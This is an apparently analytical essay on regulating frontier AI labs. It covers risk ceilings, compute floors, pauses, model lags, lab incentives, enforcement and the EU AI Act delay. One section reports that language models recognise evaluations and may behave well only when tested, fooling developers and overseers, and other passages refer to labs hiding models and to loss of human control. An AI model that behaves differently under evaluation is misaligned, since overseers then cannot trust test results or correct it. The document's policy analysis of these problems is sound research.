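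Catastrophes are an extreme case, because an overseer that waits for results learns almost nothing about the risk until one happens. Suppose an overseer thinks a company's monthly chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent. After a year without one, it should still think there is a 47 percent chance that the higher figure is correct. If the risk were 1 percent a month, it would take 25 years for the chance of a clean record to fall to 5 percent.

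Rare results also require larger punishments. If bad safeguards led to a visible incident in only one period out of ten, instead of eight out of ten, the deployer in the example would have to lose eight times as much from the suspension to be deterred from the same choice. A limit on punishment could make that impossible.

Delay weakens the hybrid as well. If the suspension comes two periods after use instead of one, a deployer with a discount factor of 0.5 gives it a quarter of the weight of an immediate suspension, while the overseer still gives it 90 percent. The false-alarm rate at which the hybrid becomes a plain cap then falls from 31 percent to 16 percent. A third period of delay lowers it to 9 percent.

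If the harm is irreversible, a suspension afterward may achieve nothing. The catastrophe in Gan's model of risk ceilings is a permanent loss of human control over AI, so the rule has to rely on an assessment made beforehand. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the final AI model would be 57 times as hazardous as the ceiling allows without safety research. Assessors would have to confirm that safety research had removed 98.2 percent of the hazard. Removing only 96.5 percent would leave twice the hazard the ceiling allows. Gan assumes that assessors can measure hazard accurately, and notes that nobody has yet measured how much hazard safety research removes.

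An assessment has an advantage over waiting for incidents, because a company can predict the verdict much better than it can predict an accident by running the assessors' tests itself before it decides what to release. In Halac and Yared's terms, its forecast is precise, which favours a rule on results. However, the company is predicting a test score, so the rule works only as well as that score reflects the actual risk.

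### Who does the measuring

Banking regulators have tried basing rules on banks' own risk assessments. From 2007, large German banks could use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default, and riskier loans required more capital. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so two banks could lend to the same firm while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement.

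The banks seem to have known that their estimates were too low, since they charged similar or higher interest rates on these loans. The estimates were furthest below actual default rates where banks had the most to gain. The underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform, so it did not come simply from banks lowering their estimates for existing borrowers when the rule changed. Behn and colleagues conclude that the new rule made the models less accurate by changing the banks' incentives. A simpler rule can therefore work better than a precise one when regulators can't easily detect manipulation.

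Suppose, by analogy, that assessments understated an AI company's hazard by the same percentages. A ceiling of 1 percent a month would then allow an actual hazard of 1.3 to 1.4 percent, and the chance of catastrophe over a year would be 14 to 16 percent instead of 11 percent. Lowering the ceiling to compensate might backfire. *Rational blinders*, a theoretical paper on the same kind of bank regulation, finds that stricter capital requirements can lead more banks to adopt optimistic models and take more risk.

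An outside assessor may not solve the problem if the company chooses and pays it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that hired their own environmental auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year field experiment, the researchers changed the audit market to give auditors a reason to be accurate. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. The experiment provides stronger evidence than the banking study that incentives cause misreporting, because the researchers changed the incentives themselves.

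A short-sighted deployer will work harder to influence a measure whose consequences come sooner. Passing an assessment before launch brings revenue immediately, while a low incident count prevents a penalty that may be several periods away. The deployer therefore has more reason to manipulate the assessment than the incident count. An overseer that uses both measures should probably assign its independent staff to the assessment first.

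### Models that recognise a test

AI creates a measurement problem that banks and factories don't have, because the system being tested may detect the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 percent. Among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest.

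A model's ability to recognise a test matters to the overseer only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's latest safety documentation does not make clear how common this awareness is and barely estimates its effect on the model's behaviour.

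If the overseer in the hybrid example used a test instead of an incident count, and a system with bad safeguards recognised half of its tests and behaved well in them, the test would catch bad safeguards 40 percent of the time instead of 80. That would halve the false-alarm rate the hybrid can tolerate. More realistic tests would help. Watching systems in ordinary use avoids the problem, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

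The example also assumes that the deployer knows whether its safeguards work. A model that behaves well only in tests can fool even its developer. A deployer fooled in this way believes it qualifies for the upper limit, so the threat of suspension can't keep it at the lower one. The main reason to judge the deployer by results was that it had better information than the overseer. If it no longer does, the overseer should keep the upper limit close to the plain cap, even when test scores are good.

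## How do the rules proposed for frontier AI labs compare?

Several proposals published in 2026 would slow the most advanced AI labs, and each uses one or more of the levers described so far. The lab is the deployer, and the overseer is usually the US government. Most models that compare these proposals calculate how much danger would remain if labs obeyed each rule. Fewer account for what a lab would want to do.

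### Four options and a waiting period

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published four options for the US government. The group would start with the simplest and work towards those that are better but harder to carry out.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a lab uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making labs use all their compute to serve outside customers. Labs would keep earning money, but they could stockpile training data in advance, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

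The next option sets compute floors. A lab would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Since auditors would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, the lab would have to publish the code and results from its safety compute. If it used that compute for capability research, it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. But a lab won't use its secret methods in research it has to publish, which could make the safety work less useful. The group would therefore start with a safety floor of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

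A model lag would instead let a lab use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get new models before labs used them to build the next ones. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research.

The last option is a risk ceiling of about 1 percent a month for each company, based on a weighted average of outside assessors' estimates. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best rule if the assessors did their job well, but admits that 1 percent is enormously high. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Because the rule depends on judgement, a government could also use it to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a floor that applies to every lab.

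In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. This is a short model lag that applies only after a large jump in ability.

### A model of one lab

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan compares rules proposed for frontier AI labs in a single model. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without regulation, the lab reaches that endpoint in 18 months and devotes 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Compute doubles every six months and stronger AI speeds up research, so the second half of the progress takes only about three months.

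The hazard in any month is

[h + k × (pace of progress)] × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of running a model at the current capability for a month, and k is the danger of each further step in capability. Both grow with capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every 0.69 added to it halves the hazard. A slower lab has more time to build up S before reaching the most dangerous levels, but it also spends more months exposed to h. The total danger from the steps depends on how far the lab raises capability, not on how fast.

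Each month of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Adding compute has diminishing returns. If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, it learns only 2.7 times as fast.

Gan asks whether an overseer can promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling is a combined hazard of 4.9 percent a month for three companies, or about 1.6 percent each. Under the deadline, each stage of progress can arrive at most 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up with a lab that stopped.

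The final model's hazard starts at 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all its compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes, the lab could not keep both promises under any rule.

One plan keeps both if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. The lab spends the first year on safety research alone, then follows its original schedule a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50, and the rest goes to more safety research. At 0.69 times the assumed productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed under the assumed productivity. Customers get nothing for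 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

Better safety research lets a lab keep the promise while giving up much less service. At the assumed productivity, a lab can keep to the same ceiling by learning for 7.5 months and then giving customers 39 percent of its compute. This reduces five-year services by 4.1 percent and again leaves a risk of 8 percent. However, the plan relies on early lessons still applying to later models. If half of the knowledge became useless along the way, a year of learning would no longer be enough at the assumed productivity.

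### Six rules for the same lab

Gan also simulates six rules, based on the AI Futures Project's options and on Amodei's earlier argument for using the extra time for safety work. In the table, every rule except the safety floor delays progress by up to a year. The risk at full speed is 75 percent.

| Rule | What auditors must observe | Risk of catastrophe | Change in risk if safety research achieves nothing |
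|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors (25% safety, 7.7% left for capability research) | How the lab classifies its compute, and its published safety research | 16% | Up 5 points |
| Year-long pause, with capability compute moved to safety | That capability research stops and safety compute does safety research | 20% | Down 5 points |
| Safety floor, with compute taken from customers | Same as for compute floors | 46% | None |
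| Year-long pause, with all compute for customers | That no compute trains or improves models | 63% | Down 4 points |
| Risk ceiling of 4.9% a month | The hazard itself | 65% | The lab can never finish |
| Model lag of 21 months | Which model the lab uses for capability research | 68% | Up 17 points |

If safety research is less productive than assumed, risk rises under the rules that fix how a lab uses its compute, while a ceiling causes delay instead. Weitzman's prices and quantities differ in a similar way, since each fixes one outcome and lets the other vary. At half the assumed productivity, the ceiling delays progress by 25 months, and at a quarter by 52 months, long after a rival would have caught up.

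A low hazard can also add up to a large risk if it lasts long enough. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, and Gan rescales the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, the ceiling raises the risk by 20 percentage points because the lab spends years at dangerous levels of capability. The compute floors lower the risk by 15 percentage points under the same assumptions.

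Even at the assumed productivity, the ceiling leaves a 65 percent risk. The simulated lab changes nothing until it reaches the ceiling in month 13, then slows down just enough to stay there for about 17 months. Those months alone would carry a risk of about 56 percent. The plan that begins with a year of safety research also stays within the ceiling but leaves a 2 percent risk at that productivity.

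The pauses lower the risk slightly even if safety research is useless, because compute keeps growing and the lab later moves through the dangerous levels faster. But if the research is useless, a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab waits with a model that is already dangerous. The benefit of an early pause also depends on rapid steps being no more dangerous than slow ones. The AI Futures Project worries instead that a stockpile of unused compute could cause a dangerously fast takeoff when an international agreement ends.

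The nine-month lag in the table is much longer than anyone has proposed. In Gan's equations, it would delay the end of the period by about seven and a half months. A three-month lag, the upper end of Amodei's range, would delay it by about three and a half months. Amodei's rule would probably cause less delay, because it applies only to much stronger models.

The AI Futures Project would disagree with this ranking. It argues that fixed shares of compute provide most of their extra time early, but time is more valuable later, when stronger AI can help with safety research. Gan tests this idea too. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, a ceiling reset to use a year of delay cuts the risk by 65 points, and the floors cut it by 63. If half of all safety knowledge is lost along the way instead, the ceiling raises the risk by 2 points, and the floors lower it by 47. Nobody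 has measured either effect, so the floors are the safer choice for an overseer that doesn't know which case it faces.

### One group's judgements

All these percentages rest on a worked example from the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about the numbers. The example includes the 18 months, the 75 percent risk, the one year a rival needs to catch up, and an estimate that a risk ceiling would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan interpreted the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause, and that interpretation determines how productive safety research is in the model.

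Gan cites other estimates of the danger that are much lower. One group of forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower risk doesn't change the required productivity of 0.57 or 0.69, as long as the overseer tightens the ceiling in proportion. With a slower takeoff, in which full-speed development took 36 months, customers would lose 43 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent under the plan that starts with a year of safety research.

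### Where the safety compute comes from

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan uses the same model to ask whether a safety floor should take compute from customers or from capability research. The overseer caps customers' total loss at 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would normally get during the 18 months.

If customers give up the compute and the lab keeps a constant split, safety research gets 14.8 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers the risk to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. Early knowledge protects against more of the later hazard, and early compute is worth less to customers because models are weaker and there is less compute.

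Taking a unit of compute from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because the delay also gives safety knowledge time to accumulate. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when capability research ends. If they can use less than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after that, they lose less for the same reduction in hazard when the compute comes from capability research. If they can use more, the delay hurts them more than giving up compute now, so the compute should come from them.

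The answer also depends on the share of compute that already goes to capability research. Once that share exceeds 64 percent, taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use later. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, so the share for capability research could still be below 64 percent.

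These results discount services by 3 percent a year. With an annual discount factor of 0.5, the same formulas raise the threshold from 63.5 percent to about 98 percent. A short-sighted lab that cared about its customers' services would therefore almost always prefer slowing its capability research to cutting what it sells today. That impatience would help the overseer, because the same amount of safety compute would then remove more hazard. A lab that feared losing a race might make the opposite choice.

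### When labs choose their own speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing labs that each choose how fast to develop their capability, anywhere from pausing to racing at full speed. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and when the leading lab's capability gets ahead of safety, both labs risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The labs care only about profit, which rises with a lab's own capability and falls with its rival's.

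Let g be the speed of safety as a fraction of racing speed, α the rate at which racing raises a lab's own profit, and β the rate at which a rival's racing lowers it. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would make a race worth the same as it is under the actual, changing hazard. Fudenberg and Koh prove that labs that start level with safety and respond only to their current positions can't sustain permanent pacing if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't. Between these thresholds, either outcome is possible, so two labs may race even though both would prefer to slow down together.

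Patience matters because the hazard rises as a race goes on. Suppose a year of racing raises a lab's own profit by about 10 percent and lowers its rival's by about 5 percent, and safety advances at half racing speed. Suppose also that each year's worth of progress beyond the safety threshold adds 1.6 percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster. These figures are invented, but they keep the proportions of an example in the paper.

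| Annual discount factor of both labs | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Above 0.88 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |
| 0.72 to 0.88 | Either |
| Below 0.72 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |

Two labs with a discount factor of 0.95 could therefore pace themselves without a regulator, while two with a factor of 0.5 would race. This result is the clearest evidence in these models that impatience increases the need for outside rules.

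Secrecy is also a bigger problem for impatient labs. In a second version of the model, each lab can hide a new model for a fixed time before deploying it, so a lab that breaks the truce builds up a lead before its rival notices. Suppose the risk of disaster is a constant 3 percent a year whenever the leading deployed model is beyond the safety threshold, and profits respond as before. Pacing between two labs with a factor of 0.95 can then hold even if models stay hidden for almost eight years. With a factor of 0.5, it breaks down if they stay hidden for more than four months. Reporting rules for internal models could therefore help short-sighted labs restrain themselves, even without a cap.

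In the model, safety improves on its own, and labs cannot pay to improve it. The model also assumes that both labs understand the danger and would lose all their profits in a disaster. If they underestimated the risk, they would race at both lower and higher discount factors.

### When another country keeps racing

A domestic rule can make the world less safe if it lets an unregulated rival catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a foreign programme that is six months behind the leader and learns about safety half as fast. The programme gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying the leader, so if the leader stops, the programme slows down as it runs out of things to copy and takes 12 months to catch up.

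| What the leading country does while its rival races | Risk of catastrophe from either country |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% |
| Model lag | 87% |
| Compute floors (5% capability research, 25% safety) | 41% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% |

The ceiling and the lag lower the risk from the leader's own models, but they slow the leader late, when its models are already dangerous. The rival can then catch up, leaving two dangerous programmes instead of one. The floors spread the delay over the whole period. If both countries paused for 12 months, the risk would be 27 percent, only slightly lower than if the leader paused alone. But a joint pause could last longer, and 24 months would reduce the risk to 7 percent.

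These numbers hold only if the first country to reach the final level ends the danger from both programmes. If each programme instead stays dangerous until it finishes, the 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 79 percent. Most of the pause's benefit therefore depends on the winner being able to stop the loser's AI.

A joint pause also becomes harder to enforce as compute grows. A country that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader, but one that starts two years later needs only 5.7. The other side therefore has to detect cheating sooner and spend more on monitoring. With Gan's illustrative costs and benefits, both countries still gain from the agreement until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. This calculation doesn't apply discounting within each round of the agreement. Gan notes that discounting would reduce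 the cheater's loss from late detection, so short-sighted governments would need more monitoring to keep a pause going.

### How a short-sighted lab would respond

Only Fudenberg and Koh model what labs want. Gan's two papers on a single lab assume that the lab follows the rule, and the allocation paper states that the lab has no private objective. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the countries decide whether to cheat, but their labs obey. Gan's risk figures are therefore estimates for obedient labs, and predictions about impatient labs require further inference.

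One way to estimate how hard a lab would resist a rule is to treat Gan's value of customer services as the lab's revenue. The next table applies Gan's formulas with annual discount factors of 0.97, which Gan uses, and 0.5.

| Rule | Change in revenue when the rule starts | Five-year loss with a factor of 0.97 | Five-year loss with a factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long pause, all compute for customers | Up 49% | 3% | 6% |
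| Year-long pause, capability compute moved to safety | None | 3% | 9% |
| Compute floors | Up 22% | 3% | 9% |
| A year of safety research first, then the original schedule | Down 100% | 13% | 40% |

Most of the losses come in the first 30 months, so they weigh more on the short-sighted lab. That lab has the strongest reason to fight or evade the plan that starts with a year of safety research, although that plan leaves the least risk.

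The compute floors look more promising. They leave the lowest risk of the six simulated rules, and they raise revenue immediately by moving compute from capability research to customers. In the earlier example of dividing compute between customers and training, a 70 percent floor on the customers' share would move only 3 percentage points of the impatient lab's compute, compared with 19 of the patient lab's. The impatient lab would cheat on the safety floor, since safety research reduces revenue now and brings benefits later. Requiring the lab to publish the results would limit one kind of cheating, but it could still fill its safety quota with easy, useless work.

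A short-sighted lab should also find a model lag fairly easy to accept. Better research tools bring benefits only when the next model arrives, so losing them matters less to a short-sighted lab than to a patient one. But if a lab in a race expects a rival to overtake it soon, it has an immediate reason to use its newest model secretly.

A risk ceiling gives a short-sighted lab the most room to make things worse without breaking the rule. The lab in Gan's simulation made no extra effort on safety until it reached the ceiling, although starting with a year of safety research would have been far safer. Gan programmed this late response rather than deriving it from impatience, but an impatient lab has a strong reason to choose it, because early safety research costs money now and prevents delays only a year or more later. An overseer that sets a ceiling should therefore also require safety research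 from the beginning, when the measured hazard is still low and the lab sees little need for it.

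## What if the overseer cannot keep to its own rule?

A rule restrains a deployer only if the deployer expects the overseer to keep it. An overseer may change its mind because circumstances have made the rule painful, because its punishments are too weak, or because an election is close.

### Why a good rule is hard to keep

An overseer that knows all the facts and at each point chooses what is best from then on can get a worse result than one bound by a rule. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there. But once houses are there, the best policy is to protect them with dams. People who foresee this build the houses, and the government then has to pay for the dams.

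The general argument needs only two periods. People's choices in the first period depend on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period those choices are in the past, so an overseer with a free hand ignores its policy's effect on them. An overseer that could bind itself would also count

(the effect of the later policy on earlier choices) × (the value of those choices to society).

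The two overseers choose the same policy only if one of these terms is zero. The problem does not come from impatience, since Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future. Nor does it require conflicting aims; Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households.

AI customers can have the same effect as the houses. In the running example, suppose the overseer announces a cap of 0.24 that starts next period. Before then, the deployer signs up customers, who rebuild their work around the system and would lose 0.2 per unit of use if cut off. The overseer subtracts this loss from the 0.76 of harm it counts per unit, so it would reduce use only to 0.44. A deployer that foresees this signs up 0.44 and keeps every customer. The overseer's net value is then 0.009, compared with 0.029 if the deployer had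 believed the announcement. If customers would lose 0.36 per unit, the deployer could sign up 0.60, as if there were no cap.

### What the deployer does when it expects a change

Usually the deployer can only guess whether the overseer will give in. Suppose preparing each unit of next period's use costs 0.05 today, and anything prepared above 0.24 is wasted if the cap holds. The short-sighted deployer prepares more than 0.24 only if it sees at least a 28 percent chance that the overseer will drop the cap. For a deployer with a discount factor of 0.95 that bears half the harm, the threshold is 14 percent. At a 50 percent chance, the short-sighted deployer prepares 0.40 and the patient one 0.51. Impatience discourages betting on a relaxation because the cost comes today and any benefit comes next period.

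Under a charge, even a small doubt that the overseer will enforce it increases use. Suppose contracts fix next period's use in advance, preparation is free, and the deployer sees a 50% chance that the overseer will waive the charge of 0.36. The deployer then expects to pay 0.18 per unit and signs contracts for 0.42. Each additional 10 percentage points in the perceived chance of a waiver adds 0.036 to use.

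Doubt about whether the overseer will impose a charge also discourages safety spending, especially if the deployer is impatient. Suppose a safeguard costs 0.05 today and would reduce the deployer's charges by 0.12 next period. A deployer with a discount factor of 0.5 stops buying the safeguard once the chance that the overseer will waive the charges exceeds 17 percent, while one with a factor of 0.95 buys it until that chance reaches 56 percent.

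Economists have studied the same problem with carbon taxes. Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004), in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, point out that a high tax would encourage companies to invest in low-carbon technology. Once they have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win votes, so companies that foresee this don't invest. Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, show that a company may also refuse to invest in order to force the regulator to abandon a rule. An emissions tax may not solve this, but tradeable permits can, even if nobody trades them. By analogy, a risk ceiling for AI would be hard to enforce if no lab had developed the safeguards needed to comply.

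A deployer can also influence an overseer that rewrites its rules after every new product. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) models a regulator that chooses the market rules it considers best after each release of a language model. In one case, a release makes a regulator that aims for fairness switch rules, which raises one party's payoff to 0.52 and lowers the other's to 0.46. Keeping the old rules also has a drawback, because they are no longer the best ones after 43 to 53 percent of releases.

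### When the deployer can break the limit and pay

Even a determined overseer may lack strong punishments. In 2015, 92 countries had rules limiting their own deficits, debt or spending, but governments comply with such limits only about half the time, according to figures cited by Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*. Their model has a government that privately knows how urgently it needs to spend. Society can't stop it from borrowing and can only attach a penalty to each level of borrowing. The penalties have a maximum and hurt society too. If θ is the urgency, b the borrowing and P the penalty, the two parties want to maximise

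society: θU(b) + δ[V(b) − P]

government: θU(b) + βδ[V(b) − P],

where U is the value of spending now, V is the value of the future, and β is below 1. The government therefore gives too little weight to both future welfare and the penalty. Apart from the penalty, this is close to Amador and colleagues' savings model, with the overseer as society and the deployer as the government.

Halac and Yared prove that, apart from some special cases, the best penalty is either zero or the maximum. Society shares the harm from every penalty, so it does better without penalties that rise gradually, which would let a government with a greater need borrow a little more for a slightly larger penalty. It can instead hold governments with similar needs to the same borrowing without a penalty, or remove the middle options so that some governments borrow less and others more. Which is better depends on how common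 each level of need is.

For many common distributions of need, the best rule is a single limit with the maximum penalty for any breach. Governments with little need borrow as much as they like, those with more need stop at the limit, and those with the greatest need may break it. If the maximum penalty is severe enough, no government breaks the limit, and the limit equals the cap an overseer would choose if enforcement were perfect.

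In the AI case, suppose again that the overseer's ideal level of use is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that only the deployer can see it, and that the deployer wants 0.36 more than that ideal. With perfect enforcement, the best cap is 0.64. At the highest demand, the deployer gains (1.36 − 0.64)²/2, or 0.26, by breaking that cap. If the harshest punishment immediately lowers each party's payoff by P, the tightest limit that the deployer will always respect is 1.36 − √(2P).

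| Harshest punishment | Tightest limit the deployer always respects | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.067 |
| 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.070 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.087 |
| 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.104 |
| None | None | 0.130 |

An overseer with weak punishments should set a looser limit. If it sets the limit at 0.64 when its harshest punishment is 0.10, the deployer breaks the limit 27 percent of the time. The average error, including the overseer's own losses from punishing, then rises to 0.142, which is worse than with no rule.

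Halac and Yared also find that the best rule can be one that is sometimes broken, when penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare. Suppose the overseer's ideal is 0.24 in ordinary periods and 0.80 in a surge, which happens 5 percent of the time, and the harshest punishment is 0.10. The deployer would respect a limit of 0.71 in a surge, but that limit does nothing in ordinary periods, when the deployer wants only 0.60. The deployer would keep to a limit of 0.24 in ordinary periods but break it in a surge and take the punishment. Compared with full information, the overseer loses an average of 0.062 per period under the loose limit and 0.008 under the tight one. Of these two limits, the tight one is better as long as surges occur less than 29 percent of the time.

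These results apply to punishments that hurt both sides, such as suspensions. An overseer should therefore reserve suspensions for clear breaches of a limit and not impose small ones for small excesses. Halac and Yared note that graded penalties could achieve the ideal outcome if they hurt only the government. A fine that only the deployer bears can therefore rise with the size of the breach, much like a charge.

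Frequent breaches may also make a rule harder to restore. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), a model of ethics in the drug industry, finds that once companies have nearly abandoned compliance, restoring it within a given time takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it would have. The paper suggests that AI companies might similarly come to treat fines as an ordinary cost of business. Halac and Yared describe an example from government, in which Chile broke its fiscal rule in 2009 and the next administration kept ignoring it.

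### When the overseer is the short-sighted one

So far the overseer has been the more patient party. Now suppose an elected official with a discount factor of 0.5 sets the rule for a deployer that plans for decades and has a factor of 0.95. If the deployer bears all the harm, it chooses 0.24 on its own, while the official would like 0.60. A cap of 0.60 has no effect because the deployer already stays below it.

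The official might then push for more use. A subsidy of 0.36 per unit would raise the deployer's chosen level of use to 0.60, as would an order or government contract requiring that level. The official would count this as a gain of 0.065, ignoring the cost of the subsidy. But the deployer gives more weight to later harm, and by its estimate the value of the system would fall from 0.029 to −0.036. A deployer that bears only half the harm chooses 0.62, so the official would see little need to change its use, although a patient overseer would want to cut it by more than half.

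Elections could also make the rule change over time. Suppose an official has a discount factor of 0.95, cares only about harm that occurs during their time in office, and has a 53 percent chance of re-election. Harm from use early in the term arrives before the election, so the official wants a cap of 0.24. Harm from use just before the election arrives afterward and counts for about half, so the preferred cap rises to 0.60. A deployer that expected this would have reason to prepare for more customers before each election.

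Governments can be present-biased even if their citizens are not. Halac and Yared cite one reason, which is that politicians value spending more when they control it, and they may soon lose office. Another is that citizens discount the future at different rates, which makes their combined preferences present-biased. The actual horizon gap is therefore hard to predict. A company run by long-serving founders might look further ahead than the government that regulates it, but competition could still make the company rush.

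### The EU moves its dates

The EU's AI Act shows how an overseer can postpone a rule before it takes effect. Duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, which its executive vice president, Henna Virkkunen, said was "not about backing down from the rules" (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Negotiations broke down the following spring, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Update* advised companies to prepare for the original date. The Council gave the delay final approval on 29 June 2026, five weeks before that date (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

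The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives practical reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time, and keeping the date would have made compliance much more expensive. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists legal certainty and competitiveness as further aims. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the delay inevitable because the August date was practically impossible to meet.

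Critics object mainly to how the delay interacts with an exemption for existing systems. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that this encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most duties. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) also quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system launched in time could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Campaign groups blamed lobbying. By their count, 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent were with NGOs.

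In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the delay from the other side, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU gave itself more time without fixing this.

The case fits Kydland and Prescott's argument only partly, because by the official account the overseers were late. But the effect on expectations may be similar. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they had to, while those that bet on a delay did not, so companies have less reason to prepare early for December 2027. Short-sighted companies also gain most from delay. If compliance costs 100 on the day the duties start, a 16-month delay reduces the present value of that cost to 93 for a company with an annual discount factor of 0.95 and to 40 for one with a factor of 0.5.

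The exemption may weaken over time, because AI companies change their products often and a significant change ends it. But the exemption could discourage a company from making a safety improvement that requires a new design.

### Ways to protect a rule

The simplest protection is to act before anyone depends on the system. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example could have banned building there. Similarly, an overseer that limits sign-ups to 0.24 from the start never has to cut anyone off, so it has no reason to relax the limit unless demand or harm changes.

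If customers already depend on the system, an independent agency may be better at keeping the rule. Hepburn and colleagues recommend delegation for carbon taxes, borrowing the idea from monetary policy. In the example where disruption costs 0.2 per unit, an agency head who counted harm as 0.96 per unit instead of 0.76 would still enforce the cap of 0.24. But if the same person set the cap before anyone had signed up, they would choose 0.04, which is much too strict. The law should therefore fix the agency's target as well as its independence. The agency also needs protection from dismissals and budget cuts, because a short-sighted government would gain 0.065 per period by its own reckoning if it overruled the agency and raised use from 0.24 to 0.60.

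An automatic schedule keeps the rule in force unless somebody changes it. When the Council agreed to extend the EU's deadlines, it inserted fixed dates, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. But the original dates were also in law, and legislators replaced them about seven months after the Commission's proposal. A schedule might last longer if it included a simple fallback, such as a cap on the number of users, that applied whenever technical standards were late. The overseer's delays would then be a weaker reason for postponing everything.

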